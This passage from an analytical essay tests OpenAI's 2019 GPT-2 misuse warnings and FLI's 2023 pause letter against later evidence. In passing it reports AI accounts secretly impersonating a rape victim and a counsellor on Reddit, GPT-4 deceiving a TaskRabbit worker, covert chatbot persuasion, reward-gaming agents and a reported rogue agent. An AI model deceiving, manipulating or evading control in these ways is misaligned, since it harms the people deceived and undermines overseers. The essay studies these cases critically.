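Even so, proportionality does rebut the objection that the principle always contradicts itself. It does not settle whether to support an AI pause, because that depends on facts people disagree about. A pause would pass the consistency test if it merely slowed down some products, but not if it would probably put the most powerful systems in the hands of a reckless government.

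Steel also argues from history, where he finds many cases in which a lack of precaution led to serious harm and relatively few in which too much of it blocked or delayed something useful. Asbestos is a standard example, because regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and by then it was too late for many people. The comparison supports taking early warnings seriously, but it probably makes precaution look better than it is, because doctors can count people with damaged lungs but nobody can count the people an abandoned invention would have helped.

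### Very large losses and unreliable probabilities

The remaining objection is that precautionary reasoning can justify almost any precaution if someone imagines a big enough disaster. The action threshold, *C*/(*eL*), approaches zero as the imagined loss grows. With *C* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, a loss of 100 gave a threshold of 2 percent, and a loss of one billion gives a threshold of two in a billion. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else.

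One reply is to ignore risks below some minimum probability. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food dye that has one chance in 10¹⁹ of giving a person cancer over 70 years, and see no reason a cautious regulator should have to ban it. They admit every proposal for setting the cut-off has problems.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when nobody can estimate the probabilities, the threat is realistic, the alternatives could end unacceptably, and people would give up little that they care about by being cautious. Steel objects that the choice is then so easy that most other decision rules would lead to it too. An AI pause would probably not meet Gardiner's conditions, since its opponents think people would give up a lot.

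Another reply is that if a pause could also lead to the disaster, by a different route, then its expected harm is enormous too. The size of the loss then no longer decides whether to pause, and people have to go back to arguing about which route is more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can say how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They see three ways of estimating a probability and think all three fail here. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from records of similar drivers, but there is no record of similar extinctions. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a giant asteroid strike from physics and data on thousands of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent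 among AI experts and 0.38 percent among specialists in forecasting. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that track records can show whom to trust, either. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never assigns a probability below 1 percent. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such probability estimates, and should prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

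Their critics reply that governments have to decide anyway. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast's host attributed the essay to a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. The cost-loss model supports part of this reply. A government that rejects a precaution with a threshold of 2 percent is acting as if the probability of harm were below 2 percent, even if it never states an estimate. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay on its site, then called AI Snake Oil, added that uncertainty weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

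A decision also needs less precision than a forecast, because the government only has to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. The two medians from the tournament, 3 and 0.38 percent, fall on opposite sides of a 2 percent threshold, so the disagreement matters in that case. If a precaution imposed so little burden that its threshold was 0.1 percent, either median would justify it. Unreliable probabilities are therefore a much better argument against burdensome measures than against light ones. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence behind estimates of an AI catastrophe, and recommends that analysts use other ways of expressing uncertainty besides a single probability.

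Even with a reliable probability of extinction, supporters of a six-month pause would still need to show that it would reduce the danger. If it didn't, *e* in the formula would be zero and the pause would be a waste however high *p* was.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy, where a government may restrict people's freedom and must justify doing so. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies making their own decisions. Their objection therefore applies to the government moratorium that FLI proposed as a fallback, but hardly applies to OpenAI's decision about its own model, which concerned familiar abuses such as spam.

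## GPT-2: what OpenAI claimed and what happened

Most of OpenAI's February 2019 post describes what GPT-2 could do, and many of those descriptions could have turned out wrong. OpenAI wrote that the model's writing felt close to human quality and could stay coherent for a page or more, and that about half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. OpenAI also gave the model's scores on standard language tests and listed weaknesses, including stories in which fires burned under water. Anyone with the full model could have checked these claims, but in February hardly anyone outside OpenAI had it.

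In its warning about misuse, OpenAI wrote, "We can also imagine the application of these models for malicious purposes." It listed four: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money. It added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate.

### The misuse list as a forecast

A forecast needs an event, a cause, a date, a probability and conditions. OpenAI's list names events but defines them loosely. A single misleading article would satisfy the first item, and OpenAI's own staff could have produced one quickly. OpenAI explained its decision by citing concerns about deceptive or abusive language "at scale", but did not say how much. Impersonation could mean pretending to be a particular person or inventing one.

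The warning is just as vague about the cause. "These models" refers back to "systems like GPT-2", which might mean only the model OpenAI had just built, or every larger one built later. Whether the warning came true depends largely on which meaning the reader chooses.

OpenAI gave no date or probability, and it stated no conditions, although a spammer would obviously need access to a model. It introduced the harmful uses with "We can also imagine", which is even weaker than "could". That is also weaker than "anticipate", the word OpenAI used for helpful uses when it described people building writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation systems and speech recognition.

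Although the list could not be proved wrong as a forecast, it could be tested as a claim about what GPT-2 was able to do. OpenAI's partners had GPT-2 write fake news to see whether readers believed it, and trained it on propaganda to see what it produced.

OpenAI never used the phrase "too dangerous to release" in the post, and it wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Admitting this doubt was honest, but it also made the decision harder to prove wrong. Calling the decision an experiment would have meant more if OpenAI had announced in advance which results would count as success. In May it listed some things it was considering, such as how easy each model was to use, how soon others would copy it, and whether anyone was already misusing it, but it didn't say what level of any of these would settle the matter.

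### Where OpenAI could have been wrong

Other statements in the post could have proved false. OpenAI claimed that others could reproduce GPT-2, and that withholding it would limit who did so first and allow time for discussion. It also expected performance to keep rising with more data and computing power. It promised to return to the subject within six months, and did so in August.

The expectation about data and computing power had no date, but it was testable, because researchers would have noticed within a few years if larger models had stopped improving. Instead, OpenAI scaled the same method up to GPT-3 and, with some additional training techniques, to ChatGPT. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February post, later recalled that he and his colleagues had looked at GPT-2 and seen all the successors that scaling could produce.

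OpenAI was less careful about the misuses. Clark (2024), who had since moved to Anthropic, admitted in *GPT-2 five years later* that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify each item on its list. For example, it had compared machine-written news with real news, but had run no experiment to support its claim about impersonation. Outsiders therefore had little evidence for judging whether OpenAI was right to worry.

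### Nine months of evidence

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believe news stories written by GPT-2. In their early work, they gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, generated a batch of continuations and picked the most readable. In August OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real Times articles. Picking the best samples is realistic because a propagandist would do the same, but the results don't show how many bad ones the model wrote.

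For a second study in October, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out stray advertisements. For each model, 200 online survey workers read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

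The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full 1.5-billion model 6.91. The gap between the two largest models could have been chance. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model, whose text was barely more believable than that of the version people could already download.

Many readers who spotted mistakes still called the story plausible and rated it accordingly, though one objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author was not human. These scores don't show whether readers would have come across such stories on their own, shared them or acted on them.

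At the Middlebury Institute, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned four versions, continuing each one's training on a small collection of texts so that it would pick up the texts' style and subject matter. The four collections were manifestos by white supremacist terrorists, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist writings. They prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed its last sentence back to it three times, and joined the results into one longer text. They collected about 50 such texts per version.

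Each version quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources and mostly reproduced their ideology. But the white supremacist version produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of its source texts sets out such arguments to rebut them. The study is good evidence that somebody with a few manifestos and some technical skill could build a propaganda generator, but not that any extremist group had built one.

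OpenAI also trained a program to recognise GPT-2's writing, and it was right about 95 percent of the time. OpenAI tested it on equal numbers of human and machine texts, but most websites have far more human texts. Suppose a site receives a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000. A detector that is 95 percent accurate on both kinds of text would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts, but it would also flag 49,500 that people had written. About 84 percent of the flagged posts would therefore be human. At 99.9 percent accuracy, which OpenAI estimated was the minimum for a working system, the detector would wrongly flag only 990 posts.

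An attacker could make detection even harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76 percent. The Middlebury researchers found that an outside detector, built to recognise text from a similar model called GROVER, missed most of the extremist texts they had generated. But it rarely labelled human writing as machine-generated, so even a few detections among one group's posts would be good grounds for suspicion.

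OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of plans to misuse GPT-2. It saw some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but nobody sharing working code or instructions, and no actual misuse. It concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate as we previously thought". This is the closest OpenAI came in 2019 to revealing when it had expected misuse to start. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. A government's propaganda agency, for example, would have no reason to discuss its plans on a public forum.

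OpenAI had found little misuse by November, when it made clearer forecasts than it had in February. It thought misuse would become more likely if models wrote more reliably and coherently, and it expected detection to get harder as they grew. It predicted that using language models, for good or bad purposes, would take less skill and fewer resources over time. In 2019 a user needed some knowledge of machine learning, but websites such as Talk to Transformer already let anyone type a sentence and see GPT-2 continue it. OpenAI expected easier tools like these to help less skilled attackers close part of the gap with experts. These forecasts still had no dates or probabilities, but they described what would have to change before misuse became common.

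### Who copied GPT-2

Other groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, which confirmed OpenAI's claim that others could do so. By then, the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had yet published a full-size copy of GPT-2.

Connor Leahy built a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in June and then decided not to release it. In *Addendum*, a follow-up to his announcement, he conceded that his version performed significantly worse than OpenAI's despite a nearly identical design, so knowing the design was evidently not quite enough to match OpenAI's results.

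In late August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released the first open copy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained with no previous experience of language modelling. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate. They wanted to show that GPT-2 was not, and to give other researchers a full-size model to build on.

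Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, predicted this in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He defended OpenAI's decision but wrote that a copy would probably be online within a few months, which was roughly correct. Although "a few" is vague, his prediction is much closer to a proper forecast than anything OpenAI wrote about misuse, because it has an event, a rough date and a probability word.

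OpenAI's claim that its strategy would initially limit who could reproduce GPT-2 would have been proved wrong if a rival had published a full-size copy in March. Nobody published one for about six months, after which two students were able to. OpenAI had never promised more than a temporary restriction, so its claim holds up, but only in a modest form.

Clark later suspected that withholding GPT-2 had backfired by annoying people into building their own versions, and that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had published it. The Brown students' account supports him, since they set out to replicate the model because OpenAI had not released it. His other examples include GROVER, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. GROVER is a less convincing example because its developers followed OpenAI in holding back their own largest versions at first.

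Counting replications is also a strange way to judge the policy, because nobody needs to rebuild a model that is free to download. The risk of misuse depends on when outsiders could get one. If OpenAI had published everything in February, anyone could have used the full model that day. Even if withholding it led people to make more copies, the public still had to wait until August. Clark's point is stronger as a warning about later models, because people who build one system out of irritation learn how to build the next.

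The claim about buying time for discussion is easier to confirm. In March OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, hosted a discussion of when researchers should withhold their work, and in June they began a joint project on the subject. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, said the staged release had been a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent.

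Zelikman argued that refusing to release the model had forced people to think about misuse, and that a promise to wait for better laws would have had less effect. A well-publicised release with a list of dangers might also have worked. Cohen objected that the delay hindered work on defences, because large models like GPT-2 were then the best tools for spotting text that the same models had written. Cohen thought it slowed that work more than it slowed the people copying the model.

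### A thousand fake comments

In the last week of October 2019, just before OpenAI released the full model, Harvard undergraduate Max Weiss used GPT-2 to flood a US government website with comments, a test he described in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*. A federal agency was inviting public comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Agencies have to consider relevant comments before they decide.

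Weiss fine-tuned GPT-2 on 18,896 comments that people had submitted about similar proposals in other states, after replacing the names of those states with Idaho. The model generated 179,034 new comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them, kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant, and wrote a program to submit them at random intervals over four days. Most of the submitted comments came from a single university internet address. The website accepted all 1,001, which made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments it received.

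Weiss then asked 108 people, all of whom had passed a short test with obvious examples, to tell his comments from the others. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, no better than chance. But he had thrown out the worst half of what he read, and comments on government proposals are easy to imitate because campaigners often give supporters a text to copy. When the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

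Bots had done something similar in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on internet regulation. Most came from campaigns that swapped synonyms in and out of fixed sentences, and researchers caught them because the sentences were so alike. Zelikman cited this case in 2019 to explain his worry about GPT-2. He thought the main danger was astroturfing, or faking public support, because the model could write endless comments that did not resemble one another. Eight months later, Weiss showed that the model could write such comments.

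The test supports OpenAI's claim that people could use models like GPT-2 to fake content in bulk, and it did not take an expert. Harvard University's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) reports that Weiss ran the program on a laptop in his dorm room and said he was not an expert coder. However, OpenAI had listed fake posts on social media, not on government websites, so a strict judge could refuse to count the test. A forecast with resolution criteria would have settled in advance whether it counted.

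It is a bigger problem for OpenAI's release strategy. Weiss used the 124-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish on the first day. With patient human editing, that small model was enough for this purpose, so withholding the larger ones could not have stopped him.

It also weakens the finding that nobody was misusing GPT-2. OpenAI was looking for malicious users on forums while a bot was writing more than half of the comments on a federal website. Weiss told the agency afterwards, which someone who meant harm would not have done. Still, Weiss was running a test, and neither he nor OpenAI reported a malicious campaign that used GPT-2 in 2019.

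### The four misuses with later models

In 2024, Clark wrote that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later. He thought the harm had been smaller than OpenAI expected and that the internet "still has integrity". Mass-producing low-grade web content to make money, which OpenAI had not listed, was probably the most disruptive use of language models.

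Clark's account is easier to believe because he was criticizing his own forecast. But he gave no counts of spam, phishing messages or fake news sites, so his account of those misuses is an informed insider's impression from 2024.

Clark's explanation for the delay is that he and his colleagues had asked in 2019 what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had OpenAI's skills and money. Misuse became common once products such as ChatGPT made the technology simple enough for anyone to use. This matches OpenAI's November 2019 prediction that better writing and easier tools would make misuse more likely. Clark's account therefore supports OpenAI's later, more careful forecasts better than it supports the February list.

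One of the clearest cases of impersonation also comes from an experiment. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich secretly used a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model's accounts pretended to be, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and they changed people's minds more successfully than about 98 percent of the forum's users. These were invented people rather than real ones, so whether this counts as impersonation depends on how one reads OpenAI's list.

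There is also plenty of evidence that people use language models to fake social media posts, but much less that it works. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews propaganda campaigns that operators in countries including Russia, China and Iran ran with ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recently, the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they persuaded anyone.

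These examples are biased because they include only campaigns that somebody caught. A more skilful operation might still be running unnoticed. But if fake accounts regularly changed large numbers of minds, it would be surprising that so many known campaigns had almost no audience.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and outside it

Misleading news and fake posts do most of their damage when people believe them, so experiments on persuasion also bear on OpenAI's list. In the laboratory, current models persuade people very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of people, including champion debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight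 hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Most of this advantage came from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity, though Linch notes that participants gave only fractions of a pound.

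Other studies from 2026 had similar results. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the finding from opinions to political behaviour. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with facts and evidence, but the more they included, the less accurate they tended to be.

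All of this happened in conversations that people had agreed to join. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried something closer to the deception OpenAI had worried about. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, it quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by 21 points.

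One percentage point could still decide a close vote if a company secretly did this with a chatbot that most voters used. An ordinary propagandist, though, has trouble getting anyone to pay attention. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that campaigns tried AI text messages in the 2026 US midterm elections. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

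*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. OpenAI's list is mostly about deception, while most of the laboratory results are about open argument. A model's debate wins are therefore weaker evidence for OpenAI's warning than they first appear. The eight-week experiment is more relevant, and it found a small effect.

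### Whether later misuse counts

One argument for counting misuse of later models is OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI attributed its decision to concerns about "large language models", introduced its list with a sentence about "systems like GPT-2", and wrote that such concerns might grow over time. Anyone who read the post in 2019 could have taken it to cover later models, so a defender who points to misuse of ChatGPT is not changing the definition after the fact.

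OpenAI's list of helpful uses supports this reading. It said that systems like GPT-2 could lead to more capable dialogue agents, and few people would object to counting ChatGPT as one. If OpenAI gets credit for that prediction because of a later model, it should also get credit for its warnings when people use later models to deceive others.

The case against begins with the fact that withholding GPT-2 could prevent only what people would have done with GPT-2. Suppose our engineer drains a reservoir for fear that its dam will collapse, and ten years later a much larger dam of the same design collapses in another valley. The engineer was right about the design, but the later collapse does not show that the first dam was about to fail or that draining the reservoir was worthwhile.

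A warning about all future language models that sets no date also can't be proved wrong, like "this dam will fail some day". A critic could fairly complain that OpenAI's defenders would have claimed success even if a phishing message had taken 50 years to appear.

At least some of the people who wrote the post also seem to have wrongly expected misuse in the near future. Clark wrote that what he and his colleagues "saw as imminent and significant turned out to be further away than we thought", and OpenAI said in 2019 that the threat was less immediate than it had believed. The post itself contains no such forecast, and these remarks only partly show when they expected misuse to happen.

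Clark concluded from this that people who understand a technology may correctly foresee what others will do with it, but are poor at predicting when, on what scale and how badly. He also doubted that anyone could have held the technology back for long. By his rough estimate, training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later.

Even if later misuse counts, it is weak evidence that OpenAI was right, because both sides expected it. Spammers and propagandists were active long before 2019, and most sceptics would have agreed that they would use a much better text generator if they had one. The sceptics who called GPT-2 overblown mainly disputed how dangerous that particular model was.

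OpenAI deserves more credit for expecting that the same method, with more data and computing power, would produce that machine. Fewer people believed this in 2019, and it could have turned out wrong. Later misuse therefore supports OpenAI's judgement about how the technology would develop much more than its judgement about GPT-2 itself.

### The claims and their results

| Claim | Could it fail? | Result |
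|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's writing is close to human quality | Yes | Largely held up: readers found its news nearly as credible as real articles, although someone had picked the best samples |
| More data and computing power will improve performance | Yes, though it had no date | Came true |
| Some outside researchers can reproduce GPT-2 | Yes | True: more than five groups had done so by August 2019 |
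| Withholding it limits who reproduces it first | Yes, in the short term | Held for about six months, until two students published a full-size copy |
| The delay gives the field time for discussion | Yes | The discussion took place, but it might have happened anyway |
| OpenAI will discuss the strategy again in six months | Yes | It kept the promise |
| "We can also imagine" four misuses | No | No outcome could contradict it |
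| People can use GPT-2 to produce such content (the list read as a claim about ability) | Yes | Shown for fake news, propaganda and public comments; OpenAI had no experiment on impersonation |
| People will soon misuse GPT-2 itself (never stated, but some of the authors seem to have believed it) | Yes, once someone adds a date | No known malicious campaign by November 2019 |
| People will misuse language models in general in these ways | No, because it has no date | Happened, mostly later and with much better models |
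| Misuse will become more likely as models write better and tools get easier (November 2019) | Yes, though it had no date | Clark's account supports it |
| "We are not sure that it is the right decision today" | No | An admission of doubt, which no later event could refute |

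## The pause letter: what it claimed and what happened

Most of OpenAI's GPT-2 post described a system, whereas most of the pause letter consists of requests. Requests cannot be true or false, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also gave reasons for them, many of which are testable.

### What kinds of sentence the letter contains

Some of FLI's claims were about the world in March 2023. It said that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", and that nobody, including the people who built the systems, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. Claims about the present don't need a date to be testable, and critics could have answered these with evidence the same week. But the wording makes them somewhat harder to test, because a system can be "becoming" competitive for decades and no measurement separates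 a fast race from an out-of-control one.

FLI's letter opened by saying that such systems "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". This claims only a possibility, so no outcome could refute it. A century without a collapse would not refute "this dam can fail" either. FLI added that extensive research had shown the danger and that leading laboratories acknowledged it. Both claims are easy to check. The acknowledgement was real, and FLI's footnotes cite interviews in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to being a little scared and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, urged caution. The research footnote lists twelve works, including a book by FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark. The list shows that many people had argued that the danger existed, but not how large it is.

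FLI then asked four rhetorical questions, clearly expecting readers to answer no. It asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. The questions imply that AI developers might bring these things about if nobody stopped them, since there is little point in asking whether to do something impossible. FLI didn't say how likely they were, and its only hint about timing was "might eventually". A reader could fairly infer that FLI took all four prospects seriously, but not that it expected any of them by 2026. Pointing out that humans are still around therefore doesn't contradict anything in the letter.

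FLI wrote in bold that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. This is a value judgement, and like the Wingspread Statement, it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. FLI also wanted safety rules requiring systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and claimed in a footnote that there was ample legal precedent. Its example, a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". That standard is weaker, because someone can reasonably doubt that a product is safe even when its risk is acceptable.

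The letter's most confident prediction is easy to miss because FLI put it inside a request. FLI asked for well-resourced institutions to cope with "the dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". It wrote "will" rather than "can" or "might", and the prediction would apply even if the laboratories agreed to pause. But FLI gave no date and no indication of size beyond "dramatic", so nobody can prove the prediction wrong.

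### Whom a pause would have stopped

FLI's request for a six-month pause from 22 March 2023 made sense only if some laboratory was training a system more powerful than GPT-4, or would soon start, because otherwise the pause would have stopped nobody.

An earlier version of the letter was more specific. In April Altman told an audience at MIT that it had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The final text omits this claim, which was FLI's clearest factual error. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had made the same mistake in February, when they concluded from Nvidia's sales of graphics cards that GPT-5's training had begun, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). In May Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and in June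 he said the company was nowhere close to it.

Those denials covered only GPT-5. Altman also said that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out. The Decoder took this to mean plugins, which gave the model access to the internet and other tools. A pause on training would not have affected plugins.

Google is a more likely case. On 10 May, seven weeks into the proposed pause, Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". FLI suggested a measure for judging whether a model is more powerful than GPT-4, the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and that Google used about 2.4 times as much, 5.0 × 10²⁵, for Gemini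 1.0 Ultra, the largest version.

Both estimates are rough. Epoch AI based the Gemini figure partly on hardware details and partly on the model's test scores. When it used test scores to estimate the training computation of models for which it already knew the figure, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two models. Gemini Ultra appears to have been the stronger system, since Google reported record scores on 30 of 32 tests. Google did not say in May which size of Gemini it was training, but it published Ultra's results in December, so it very probably did at least some of Ultra's training during the six months.

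No other laboratory seems to have exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 1.0 × 10²⁵ for Inflection's Inflection-2. A year after the letter, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) described a database in which GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were still the two largest models. The paper warned that laboratories may keep some models secret.

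The pause would therefore probably have bound one company, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI. FLI was right that someone was training a larger system, but its call to pause "immediately" overstated how much such training was under way. Its concern looks better founded over a longer period, since xAI later trained Grok-3 with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4.

Companies were certainly racing to release products. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the letter's signers, quotes Microsoft's chief executive announcing that "a race starts today" at the launch of a search engine built on ChatGPT. Google set up a fast track for reviewing its own AI releases. But Altman pointed out that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. Whether that wait counts as control depends on how much checking one thinks such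 a system needs.

### Systems that compete with people

The letter's claim that AI systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks has held up best. In 2023 a sceptic could object that passing a simulated bar exam, as GPT-4 had, is not the same as practising law. By the end of that year Gemini Ultra had scored above 90 percent on an exam covering many subjects, becoming the first model to match human experts on it. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Stanford University's annual AI Index had found models nearing human levels in scientific reasoning and coding. Companies have released stronger models since. Exams are narrow evidence, but AI has also out-argued champion debaters and raised more money than professional fundraisers.

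Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on an index combining many capability tests rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. A prediction in 2023 that systems would level off near GPT-4 would have been wrong.

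### Understanding, predicting and controlling

FLI ran three claims together when it wrote that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control these systems. They need different evidence.

The letter's claim about understanding was close to the truth in 2023. Stuart Russell, who advised FLI on the letter, asked Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own and was using them to choose its answers. As Struckman and Kupiec recount, Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." His answer is stronger evidence than the similar remarks they collected from the letter's signers, because he had led the study that FLI cited as proof of GPT-4's abilities. Developers could see every number inside the model but could not explain how they produced a particular answer.

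FLI overstated its claim about prediction. OpenAI had expected since 2019 that larger models would perform better, and they did. Epoch AI can estimate the computation used to train a model from its test scores only because the two tend to rise together. So developers could predict roughly how good a larger model would be, but not everything it would be able to do. In FLI's review of the letter a year later, Aguirre made a more careful claim that is easier to defend. He wrote that developers do not know what capabilities or risks the next generation will have, only that they will be greater.

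The claim about control is harder to judge because it depends largely on what "reliably" means. If it means "every time", one unwanted action is enough to prove FLI right, and no developer of a complicated product could meet the standard. If it means "nearly always, in ordinary use", companies might reasonably say that they had met it. The engineering problem behind the claim is real, though. Struckman and Kupiec give the example of a program told to maximise its score in a racing game. It may drive in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the course. The program has done what its designers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. Andrew Barto, who signed the letter and pioneered the method used to train such programs, told Struckman and Kupiec that designers cannot know beforehand which solution a system will find.

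In its FAQ about the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a test that websites use to keep out bots. People had prompted the model to do this, so the episode showed that GPT-4 could deceive someone on request. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model had escaped anyone's control. OpenAI's account of a rogue agent in July 2026 is closer to what FLI meant, although a researcher writing in the Guardian urged readers to doubt it. If the account is accurate, a leading developer still lacked reliable control of its AI more than three years after the letter.

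### Jobs, productivity and disruption

The prediction of "dramatic" disruptions has no deadline, so it can't have failed yet. One can still ask whether events are moving that way.

Caixin Global gives two figures from Stanford's AI Index, productivity gains of 14 to 50 percent and a 20 percent fall in entry-level jobs. Both need caution because they come from a summary that Caixin labels as AI-generated. The wide productivity range also suggests that it covers very different kinds of work. Employers cut junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI too, such as high interest rates or earlier overhiring. To blame AI, we would need to show that jobs fell most where AI can do the work and that they would not have fallen there anyway.

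Even if AI caused the whole fall, critics and defenders of the letter could both cite these figures, because FLI never said what it meant by "dramatic". A critic who takes it to mean mass unemployment would find no sign of that here, while a defender who thinks severe harm to one group of workers is enough could point to young people looking for a first job. A fall of a fifth in entry-level jobs is still far from the letter's question about automating away "all the jobs".

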